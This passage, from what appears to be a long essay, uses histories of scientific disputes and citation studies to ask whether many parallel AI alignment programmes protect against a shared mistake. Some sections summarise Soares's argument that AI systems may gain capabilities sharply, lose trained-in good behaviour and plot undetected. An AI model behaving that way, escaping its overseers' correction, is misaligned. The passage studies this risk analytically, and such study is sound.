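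By the spring of 1945 the three plants worked in sequence. Thermal diffusion raised the concentration of uranium-235 from 0.71 to about 0.89 per cent, gaseous diffusion raised it to about 23 per cent, and the magnetic machines raised it to nearly 90. The first step was valuable because each kilogram entering the next plant contained about 25 per cent more uranium-235. Groves later regretted that nobody had thought earlier of combining the methods. Each had been developed to do the whole job, and secrecy had kept Abelson's results from people who could have used them.

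This is the clearest success for parallel work among the five cases, but the teams shared the physics and could measure enrichment in the same way, so their leaders did not have to persuade anyone to accept a rival's standards. The leaders resembled Nelson's planner, who starts several designs because early estimates are poor, though they did more than select the best design. After the war the United States kept gaseous diffusion and closed most of the rest. Engineers later solved the centrifuge's problems, and it now produces nearly all the world's enriched uranium. Dropping the centrifuge in 1942 may still have been right, because the project needed the method that would work soonest.

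### What ended the divisions

Four of the disputes were decided by a result that opponents had reason to care about. Franklin explained an instrument that every electrical laboratory was using, the sea-floor stripes matched dates that geologists had established on land, antibiotics prevented ulcers from returning, and AlexNet won a contest its rivals had entered. The two sides did not first agree on foundations in any of these cases. This supports the claim, made in favour of parallel work, that people with different starting points can recognise a success, although some opponents, such as Nollet and Jeffreys, never did.

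The histories give less support to the idea that rival groups should simply keep going. Warren and Marshall revived the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers when hardly anyone was pursuing it, and Franklin explained the Leyden jar soon after he took up electricity. Wegener's supporters kept the question of continental drift open, but oceanographers with other aims collected most of the evidence that answered it. Neural networks are the best case for persistence, because Hinton's and LeCun's groups had maintained skills that few others had when the necessary chips and data became available.

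Several of these programmes had to wait for an instrument, which somebody else often built for another purpose. Even if continental drift had had more supporters in 1930, they could not have mapped the magnetism of the ocean floor without a suitable magnetometer. In Soares's toy model, adding paths does not shorten this part of the wait. If several rival programmes depend on the same missing instrument, their delays are also linked, and a field gains less from having many of them.

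Funders influenced these fields in different ways. The Canadian institute kept a minority of researchers working, while the US Navy paid for measurements that happened to settle someone else's dispute. DARPA went further and changed what its researchers had to achieve. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that DARPA had the money and authority to make benchmarking the norm. Groves could order separate teams to pass their product to one another. A foundation that pays for a few alignment projects has much less power than DARPA or Groves had.

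### Psychology and the histories nobody writes

Psychology, by contrast, has had rival schools for more than a century without one winning over the rest. In the early 1900s, researchers in Würzburg reported that trained observers could have thoughts without any mental images. Edward Titchener's observers at Cornell, who used a similar method of introspection, kept finding images. Neither laboratory could check what the other's observers had experienced. From 1913, John B. Watson urged psychologists to give up introspection and study only behaviour, while Gestalt psychologists and psychoanalysts pursued different questions.

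Public experiments did not end the disagreements either. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days without a reward, then began leaving food at the end. Within about two days these rats made as few errors as others that had received food all along. Tolman concluded that they had already learned a map of the maze. This was awkward for psychologists who thought rewards strengthen particular responses. But Clark Hull, their leading theorist, could say that reward also affected how eagerly the rats ran, and he later added a term for this to his equations. The two camps ran many more maze experiments until, in the 1950s and 1960s, younger psychologists moved on to other questions.

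Most academic psychologists now study mental processes, but behaviourists and psychoanalysts still have their own journals and training. Therapists from rival schools agree that patients should get better, and they have compared their treatments in hundreds of trials. For depression, the differences between established therapies have usually been small. So a shared measure of success may not settle a dispute if the rivals score about the same.

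Unresolved disputes like these make poor stories, and they are probably more common than the famous cases suggest. Suppose that 20 of 100 divided fields eventually agree, and that historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 80. Then 60 per cent of the fields readers know about will have reached agreement, compared with 20 per cent of all divided fields. The five cases in this section cannot correct this bias, because people remember all of them for how they ended.

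The same problem affects judgements about stubborn minorities, because counting only those that won makes persistence look wiser than it is. The neural network researchers are famous because they turned out to be right. A few physicists and chemists have also worked for decades on cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a jar at room temperature, and have still not persuaded their colleagues.

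Good ideas that were dropped too early are also hard to count, because if a field never returns to an idea, nobody learns that dropping it was a mistake. Radomski and colleagues consider such cases rare, but the most prominent examples they name, Mendel's genetics, Wegener's continental drift and the bacterial hypothesis, are all ideas that researchers eventually revived.

### Deadlines and final tests

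Many alignment researchers believe that they have limited time and that they cannot safely test a method on a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Most of the historical cases differ in both respects.

| Field | How long it was divided | Deadline | How people could test the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 50 years | None | Cheap experiments, dangerous mainly to the experimenter |
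| Continental drift | About 55 years | None | Measurements of what had already happened |
| Peptic ulcers | About a century, with the bacterial side often inactive | None, though patients suffered from the delay | Trials on patients |
| Neural networks | About 55 years | None | Harmless tests on stored data |
| Uranium separation | About 3 years | The war | Measurements of enrichment at every stage |

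The four fields without a deadline took half a century or more to settle on an approach. Wentworth hoped in 2022 that alignment would do so within 5 to 10 years, but only the Manhattan Project worked that fast. It had an enormous budget, a single authority and an agreed theory, all of which a divided field usually lacks.

Earth scientists had a similar testing problem because they could not move continents, but the sea floor held a record of millions of years of movement. Alignment researchers have no record of how people fared with systems much more capable than themselves. They can try a treatment on weaker or more limited cases, as doctors did. But medical researchers already agreed that a patient's recovery counts in favour of a drug, while alignment researchers have not agreed on whether success with weaker systems counts in favour of a method.

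Even the Manhattan Project's scientists used one of their bombs without a full test. They tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 because its design was complicated and they doubted it would work. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later was simpler, and no one had ever detonated one like it. Its designers had used smaller experiments to measure how the uranium behaved, and they agreed on how to calculate the rest.

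## What publication records show about dominant schools and their rivals

Historians mostly write about disputes that ended memorably, but publication databases also cover thousands of small fields that nobody has described. Researchers have used these databases to test a remark by the physicist Max Planck, often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time". Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

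Planck's remark suggests that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) notes that earlier tests gave this idea little support. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) reports that in some historical cases, including the acceptance of plate tectonics, senior scientists changed their minds sooner than their juniors. But a leading scientist of any age might hold a field back by discouraging rivals from entering it.

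### Subfields after a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. The team used software to find papers on topics closely related to each paper that a scientist's laboratory had published in the last five years of the scientist's life. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, with an average of about 76 papers each by the time of the death. They compared these with 31,142 subfields in which a similar leading scientist was still alive. Publication in the two groups had followed similar trends until the deaths, so it is reasonable to attribute the later differences to the deaths.

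| Papers in the subfield, excluding the dead scientist's own | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of their year | about +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter of their year | about −3%, which could be chance |

The total number of papers rose by about 5 per cent, which could be chance. The main change was therefore in who wrote them. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before, although few were new to science. The dead scientist's established competitors did not account for the growth. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics, but mostly cited research from outside it and drew on more recent ideas.

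The co-authors' decline may reflect the loss of an intellectually close partner. In a newer study of such deaths, *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who had been intellectually close to the dead scientist.

These results support only part of Planck's remark. They show that new people and ideas enter a subfield after a leader dies, but not that anyone had refused to accept a better theory. The newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote less on other subjects, so the subfield gained variety partly at the expense of others. Azoulay and colleagues declined to say whether science as a whole was better off.

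### Barriers that nobody has to enforce

Few leading scientists were in a position to keep outsiders away by rejecting their papers and grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 scientists studied sat on the panels that review applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that a leader's presence was usually enough to deter outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a scientist with an above-median number of citations, but by only about 4 per cent after the death of one with fewer.

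Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers, said in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) that a star scientist can be powerful without doing anything, because many people in the field have a stake in the success of the star's ideas. Zollman added that scientists usually have more ideas than time, so an outsider who expects a difficult reception can work on something else.

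A leader's former co-authors may continue to keep outsiders out of a subfield. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, papers by outsiders rose by about 14 per cent where relatively few of the co-authors had recently served on grant panels, but did not rise where more of them had. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often where researchers closely shared methods or mostly wrote papers with one another, but these differences could be due to chance.

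This is a problem for the advice to let researchers follow their own intuitions. An outsider with a promising idea may never pursue it, even if nobody forbids it, and the field will have no record of the missing programme. Funders who wait for rival proposals could mistake their absence for agreement.

Formal barriers can keep newcomers out too. In January 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals publish them, tightened its rules on who must vouch for a new author. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) estimates that the number of newcomers fell by 21 per cent in computer science and by about 49 per cent in economics and quantitative biology. The fall in physics and mathematics was about 6 per cent, which could be chance. The paper partly attributes the difference to how many co-authors researchers have, since those with few contacts find it harder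 to get an endorsement. But mathematicians on the site had even fewer co-authors than economists, so how established a field is on arXiv must also matter. The estimates do not measure the quality of the missing papers.

A field can also open up to lower-status researchers while its leaders are alive. Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers as neural networks displaced other methods. Those who were already successful or belonged to established teams changed topics more slowly. From 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work tended to publish more papers but receive fewer citations. The new method had made the leaders' expertise less valuable, which gave lower-status researchers an opportunity.

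Bao and colleagues report that the popularity of particular topics does not explain the result. But citations measure what other researchers chose to use, so they cannot show that everyone who kept to an older method was making a scientific mistake. For example, researchers who kept working on neural networks before 2012 would have scored badly on the same test.

### Whether independent groups are right more often

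Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked whether published findings were true, which citations cannot show. They compared 51,292 claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction. Fifty-six per cent of the claims replicated, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

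Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the automated experiments. They measured how far the papers on each claim shared authors, methods and references. For example, if two papers have four authors each and two authors in common, they have six authors between them and an overlap of a third. A claim's social independence is one minus the average author overlap between all pairs of its papers. They call a community centralised if a few people wrote many of the papers on a claim while most wrote only one.

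Claims from more centralised communities replicated less often, and the odds of replication in the most centralised were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75 per cent chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), the same claim from the most centralised would have a chance of about 52 per cent (odds of 1.08 to 1). Claims replicated more often when the papers reporting them had different authors, methods and references. A claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as one that had appeared in a single paper.

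Part of the reason may be that people rarely contradict themselves in print. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 per cent if they did not. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) similarly argues that researchers who share assumptions, methods and data are more likely to confirm one another's findings, whether or not those findings hold more generally. Agreement within a school is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

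The strength of an effect could also explain this pattern. A strong effect is easy to detect, so several unconnected laboratories may report it, and it will also tend to replicate. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Their analysis of communities also left out the 89 per cent of claims that had appeared in only one paper.

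Even so, this is some of the best real-world evidence for separate work, because the automated experiments did not depend on any group's opinion. It supports having several teams test the same claim in different ways, a check that rival programmes would not provide if each studied its own questions.

### Large fields and the papers everyone cites

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that growth in a field can delay the discovery of good ideas. The parallel-work view might suggest the opposite, since more people could try more ideas. Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, which the Web of Science database sorts into 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, they found that attention became more concentrated as the field grew.

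| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the most-cited 1% | Share to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also kept their places longer in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers with their ranking a year later. The correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors present their ideas as additions to familiar ones. When many new ideas arrive at once, they also compete for attention, and none spreads far enough to change the field.

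A field can progress while its most-cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans point out that the most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has held first place since 1982, although few people would call the field stagnant. The paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists with opposed theories can all use it.

Chu and Evans also used a "disruption index", which is meant to show whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The index is

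(i − j) / (i + j + k).

A paper's disruption index is positive if most of the later papers that cite it do not also cite its sources. Chu and Evans estimated that 49 per cent of papers have a positive index in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27 per cent in fields with 10,000, and 13 per cent in fields with 100,000.

The index is a doubtful measure of new ideas. If everyone in a large field cites the same few famous papers, an original paper that also cites them will score badly. Some of the fall in the index could therefore be the same concentration of citations, measured a second time. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the measure outright, and *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) calls for re-evaluating earlier findings that rely on it. Azoulay and colleagues also used the index when they concluded that the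 newcomers' papers did not radically disrupt their subfields.

Age may also explain some of what looks like an effect of size. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider whether a new field explores several directions, settles on a productive set of ideas, and then grows because of them. They found that size mattered even after allowing for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out. It closely resembles Kuhn's account of a first paradigm, in which concentration would be a sign of success.

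### AI tools and the range of topics

Researchers who work separately may still choose similar problems if they use the same tools. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods. It found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

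Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. More capable or better-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, but an advantage remained in comparisons between scientists with similar early careers.

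Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper into a point, with similar papers close together. Samples of AI papers spanned a diameter 4.63 per cent smaller than samples of other papers. The amount of available data, rather than popularity or funding, explained which topics attracted AI. A scientist whose tool needs a lot of data will naturally choose questions for which others have already collected it.

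The 4.63 per cent is a difference between two groups of papers, though some later accounts describe it as a narrowing of science as a whole. The AI group is less than a hundredth of the total. The software may also rate papers that mention neural networks as similar because they share a vocabulary, even if they concern different subjects. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and their evidence on recent language models is preliminary.

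Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", and worry that researchers in them unknowingly repeat one another's work. Pairs of papers without a citation between them were usually further apart in topic than pairs with one, but the closest pairs without a citation were much closer than any pair with one. This may be partly because the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation. Still, people who ignore one another can end up doing the same thing, as some of Derex and Boyd's separate pairs did.

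Other studies are more favourable to AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to combine ideas in more unusual ways, introduce more new concepts and receive more citations, although the benefit depends on how scientists use it. Both findings could be true, since papers can each differ from earlier work and still resemble one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions evidence from particular settings that AI can direct attention to neglected areas. It also describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar subjects and only very capable AI encourages them to explore.

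The older data may therefore be a poor guide to the AI systems of late 2026, but more capable systems do not necessarily bring more variety. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) extends the concern about reduced variety to systems that carry out research themselves. In simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, uniform AI advice made researchers more alike.

### Fields that the databases miss

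All of these studies rely on institutions that a young field may lack. Professional indexers assign the keywords that Azoulay and colleagues used to define subfields, and the Web of Science sorts papers by the journals that published them. An argument between alignment researchers on LessWrong would not normally appear in either set of records. A school that dissolved before it founded a journal would probably be missing too.

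Citations are also harder to interpret when researchers disagree about what good work is. Suppose a field has one school of 90 people and another of 10, everyone writes the same number of papers, and people cite only their own school. The larger school will receive nine times as many citations across nine times as many papers, so the average paper in each school will receive the same number. But a paper that everyone in the larger school cites will have nine times as many citations as one that everyone in the smaller school cites, so a list of the field's most-cited work would mostly reflect the size of the schools.

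Losing a leader might also affect a divided field differently. The outsiders in the life sciences could take up a subfield's central questions because its members had made clear what those questions were. A programme in a divided field may have only one person who fully understands it, and that person's death could end it. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping might help a field at the start by letting people build on shared assumptions long enough to make progress. They could not test this with their data, because they chose the life sciences as an example of research within a settled paradigm.

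To find out how often separate work leads a divided field to agreement, researchers would need to sample fields while they are still divided and follow them for decades, including any that disappear.

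## The risk that every approach is wrong

Danchev and colleagues found that claims about drugs and genes held up better when the papers behind them had different authors, methods and references. Overlap between whole research programmes causes a similar problem. Running several in parallel protects a field against having picked the wrong one, but not against a mistake they all share.

### Why numbers stop helping

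Five independent approaches with a 10 per cent chance each have about a 41 per cent chance of producing a success, and fifty have over 99. Now suppose that every approach depends on the same assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that each approach succeeds half the time if it is. Each still has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one of *n* approaches succeeds is

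0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ),

which never exceeds 20 per cent.

| Number of approaches | Chance of a success if they are independent | Chance if all need the same assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 65% | just under 20% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 20% |

Nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying one programme, because its chance of success is 10 per cent in both. Kitcher's example of ten chemists leaves out the risk that every approach is wrong, since one of their two methods is sure to work if enough people use it.

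A shared assumption also changes which new programme is worth adding. If five programmes already depend on it, adding a sixth that also depends on it and has a 10 per cent chance of success raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding a programme with the same 10 per cent chance that doesn't need the assumption raises it by 8 points. Even an unrelated programme with a 0.4 per cent chance would add slightly more than the sixth.

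AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment research, suspected that the leading alignment programmes had settled on local optima and left most of the possibilities unexplored. It argued for neglected approaches by calculating that if a hundred of them each have a 1 per cent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is about 63 per cent, and with a thousand it is over 99 per cent. AE Studio said that it treated the chances as independent for simplicity. But the result changes if all the approaches depend on the same assumption. If that assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and each approach has a 5 per cent chance of being crucial when it is true, each approach still has a 1 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one is crucial, however, cannot exceed 20 per cent, whether there are a hundred approaches or a thousand.

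AE Studio's own list of ten ideas is more varied than that. It includes copying the brain's mechanisms for empathy, building provably safe AI systems, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. But three of the ten depend on better brain-computer interfaces, so slow progress there would set back all three.

Researchers might discover a shared mistake from their failures. In the original example, one failed approach lowers the probability of the assumption from 20 to 11 per cent, and five failures lower it to less than 1 per cent. But people who expect most attempts to fail anyway learn much less from each failure. If each approach has only a 1 per cent chance of success even when the assumption is true, a hundred failures lower the probability of the assumption only to about 8 per cent.

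### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers call a set of options that are all wrong a "bad lot". In 1989 Bas van Fraassen attacked inference to the best explanation, the habit of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. He wrote that "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot" (quoted in Schupbach 2013, *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*).

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, illustrates the problem with an example adapted from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and small footsteps in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They consider three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but is almost certainly wrong, because they haven't considered the likeliest explanation, a mouse.

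Van Fraassen argued that nobody should think the best available theory is probably true unless they already think the truth is probably among the available theories. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that one of the available theories is right and, if one is, a 90 per cent chance on the evidence that it is the best one. The best theory then has a 36 per cent chance of being right.

Schupbach replied that any method of reasoning gives bad results from bad material. Valid deduction can lead to false conclusions when its premises are false, but that isn't a flaw in deduction. Dellsén answered that the cheese example has no false premise. The evidence is real and the prank is the best of the three explanations, but the conclusion is still improbable. Schupbach also accepted that the objection might succeed against particular inferences, even if the general method is sound. That concession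 matters more to a research field than whether the method is sound in general, because the field has one particular list of approaches.

Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, thought the objection undermined itself. Critics who raise it grant that scientists can rank theories reliably, but Lipton argued that scientists could hardly do so unless most of their background beliefs were true. Since they reached those beliefs by proposing and ranking earlier theories, they must be fairly good at proposing true ones. Dellsén points out that a reliable ranking can mean one that follows the evidence or one that follows the truth. The geologists who ranked fixed continents above Wegener's theory arguably followed their evidence correctly and still put the wrong theory first.

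Other philosophers have changed the rule of inference. Lipton required that the best explanation also be good enough in its own right. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only once someone holds justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. A field without a paradigm has probably not reached that stage.

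Researchers can still pursue the best of a bad lot, since under Laudan's distinction between pursuit and acceptance they can work on an idea without believing it. The objection becomes serious when somebody has to rely on the idea. A company that uses the most promising alignment method to control a dangerous system has accepted that method, even if its researchers say they doubt it.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

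The philosopher Kyle Stanford examined historical cases to find out how often scientists overlook serious alternatives. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises his main cases, which come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that parts of a parent's body directly produce the matching parts of the child. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped both. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that this material guides the growth of organs without turning into them. August Weismann never thought of specialised cells that each keep a complete copy of the hereditary information.

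Later biologists accepted the ideas these men had missed, so those ideas were clearly serious. Stanford concluded that today's best theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. He needed to show only that modern scientists are no better than earlier ones at imagining every alternative, not that modern theories are as weak as old ones.

The critics Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that a community may come up with alternatives that no member would think of alone, and that modern science has far more people, who communicate much better. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) answered that scientific communities have become less adventurous as they have grown. Before the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists lived on private wealth and could ignore their colleagues' opinions. Professional scientists need their colleagues'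 approval to keep their jobs and, since the Second World War, also to win grants.

Stanford cited experiments on reviewers to support this. In 1977 Michael Mahoney found that reviewers rated a paper's methods and data more highly when its results agreed with their presumed views. In 2000 Resch and colleagues found that reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally strong invented studies of unorthodox ones. These experiments show that reviewers are biased, but they don't show that the bias has grown.

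Ruhmkorff objected to Stanford's choice of cases. New theories later replaced all three, so it is unsurprising that each had an alternative nobody had thought of. To estimate how often this happens, Stanford would also need to include theories that had no serious alternative, but nobody can identify those with certainty. At a 2007 symposium on Stanford's work, Anjan Chakravartty argued instead that we can avoid the problem by believing only selected parts of a theory. Stanford answers such arguments by saying that we need a way to tell in advance which parts will survive.

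These replies give alignment researchers limited comfort. Their community is small and young, so it has had less chance to make up for what individuals miss. Many of its members have worked outside universities, where the professional pressures Stanford describes are weaker, but they have often read the same few authors. But most of them don't claim to have a successful theory already. They are asking whether any idea on their list could work, which Stanford's cases cannot settle.

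### What Soares thought the plans had in common

In a 2022 survey of alignment proposals, Soares argued that most would fail for the same reason. He expected that AI systems would at some point quickly become much more capable across many subjects, while the training that had made them behave well would stop working. He called this the "sharp left turn" and asked whether each proposal would solve this problem if it achieved its own aims.

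Soares considered a plan to train AI systems to be truthful so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He objected that nobody knew how to make a system keep a chosen aim through a rapid jump in its capabilities, even an aim as simple as making diamonds. Truthfulness is harder to define than diamond, so the plan depended on already having solved the problem it was meant to solve.

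Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compared this to scanning animals' brains as they evolve. An observer might learn to read the visual system very well, and then find the scans nearly useless once one species invented language and mathematics. The reporting system might become more capable along with the first, but then people would have to find a way to keep it truthful.

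He also responded to the idea that each step of training could make a system slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. He expected many of the system's abilities to come from outside this training, just as much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. The plans differed in their methods, but in his view several relied on training to add abilities gradually enough for corrections to keep up.

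Soares made some exceptions. He thought Wentworth's work on abstraction was aimed at the central problem, though he did not believe its main hypothesis. He thought the same of some work by Kosoy and Garrabrant's aim, but expected such research to take a century at the previous decade's pace. He supported interpretability research and wanted some of it to aim higher. He forecast "death by problem not assailed", but would have thought the odds might be good if a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas" were attacking the central problem, even if he doubted every one.

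Soares wrote most of the conversations in the survey himself, checked only a few with the people concerned, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some plans. His conclusion also depends on how likely the sharp left turn is. Suppose that five plans all need abilities to grow gradually, and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of working if they do. Someone who gives gradual growth a 5 per cent chance would put the chance that at least one plan works at about 5 per cent, while someone who gives it a 90 per cent chance would put it at 87 per cent. Two people who agree about everything else in the plans could therefore disagree about whether the field is well hedged or not hedged at all.

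### The comparison with alchemy

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument again for a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where Chapter 11 is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that having half a dozen plans for surviving advanced AI is less reassuring than it may sound, because the plans could all fail. They say that if alchemists in the year 1100 had offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked, and that the same goes for plans to treat rabies from doctors who believed in the four humours.

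Alchemy is an example of many approaches failing because they shared a false assumption. Most medieval alchemists thought metals were mixtures of the same two ingredients, which they called mercury and sulphur, so they expected to make gold by changing the proportions. The idea was reasonable at the time, because iron left in some blue mineral solutions comes out coated with copper, as if one metal had become another. But lead and gold are different elements, and heating, dissolving or mixing cannot turn one into the other, so trying more recipes did not improve the chances of success.

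Alchemists could test whether they had made gold, but they kept failing for well over a thousand years, and those failures were slow to expose the mistake in their theory. Someone who expects nearly every recipe to fail because the materials are impure or the instructions obscure has little reason to blame the theory.

Chemists abandoned a shared error, the belief that they could make gold, decades before they had a good explanation of why it was an error. Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, writes that gold-making disappeared from chemistry suddenly in the 1720s, and that historians know relatively little about why. Antoine Lavoisier did not publish his list of elements until 1789. According to a LessWrong review of Principe's *The Secrets of Alchemy*, old accusations of fraud finally did more damage to gold-making than new arguments did.

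Alchemy also contributed much to chemistry. Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist* lists new alloys, acids, pigments and distilling equipment among its contributions. In 1669 Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while trying to extract gold from urine. In *Alchemy Tried in the Fire*, Newman and Principe studied the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, an American alchemist who worked with Robert Boyle, and found careful reasoning and measurement. They argue that many of modern chemistry's principles and practices come from alchemy. A review of their book in American Scientist adds that chemists in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries wanted to distance themselves from alchemists, and so encouraged the belief that chemistry had made a clean break with alchemy.

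Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that optimistic AI researchers sound like alchemists announcing grand philosophical principles. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of their book, Clara Collier replied that real alchemical texts are painfully specific about procedure, and that Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy in much the same way as he wrote about physics. She is right about how alchemists wrote, but this hardly weakens the main comparison. Starkey measured carefully and still could not make gold, which suggests that good laboratory habits do not protect against a false assumption.

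A more serious weakness is that the comparison shows what a field with a shared error looks like, but not that alignment research is such a field. We know the alchemists' recipes had no chance because we know what was wrong with them, and nobody has found an equivalent error in alignment research. A field with many incomplete theories and no agreed explanation could also be a few years from success. The essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* uses the same comparison to make that more hopeful claim, after describing years in which its author saw no real progress.

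The rabies example is also less clear than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Doctors who believed in humours could not prevent the disease. But in 1885 Louis Pasteur successfully vaccinated a boy bitten by a rabid dog, before anyone had identified the virus. Pasteur's understanding was far from mature, but he correctly assumed that he could weaken whatever caused the disease and use it to protect people. A field may therefore need a few correct assumptions much more than a complete theory.

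### Productive mistakes

Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, agreed that none of the existing alignment proposals was worth betting on, but denied that this made the work useless. Copernicus's system, for example, at first predicted the planets' positions less well than Ptolemy's, and computer science grew out of an apparently unpromising debate about the foundations of mathematics. Shimi borrowed the idea of a good mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, but mostly in the right direction.

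Shimi reviewed several alignment programmes in this spirit. He doubted, for example, that advanced AI would resemble a brain, but thought Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI had found a reliable way to bring neuroscience results into alignment. He also thought each line of inquiry eventually yields less new evidence, so the field would gain more from different kinds of researcher than from ten copies of the best one. His example was Albert Einstein, who was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at noticing what physicists' existing knowledge implied.

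If mistakes are productive in this way, programmes that all fail can still lead to a success, and simply counting successes and failures leaves out part of their value. But in Shimi's examples, something good eventually came of the mistake. Many unpromising ideas never led anywhere, and Brand's discovery of phosphorus did not give him the gold he was looking for. Alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem, and Shimi thought they might have only 5 to 15 years.

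Shimi was reassured that the researchers he discussed all understood certain basic arguments, including why systems with very different goals might all seek power. Those arguments may well be correct, and people who don't understand them may waste their time. But if one of the arguments is wrong, it could misdirect every programme on his list.

### Learning from current systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, think that ordinary engineering can correct errors before they become fatal. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they point out that OpenAI's language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI did this without first needing a general solution to alignment, by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in later versions. Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky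 and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about current systems.

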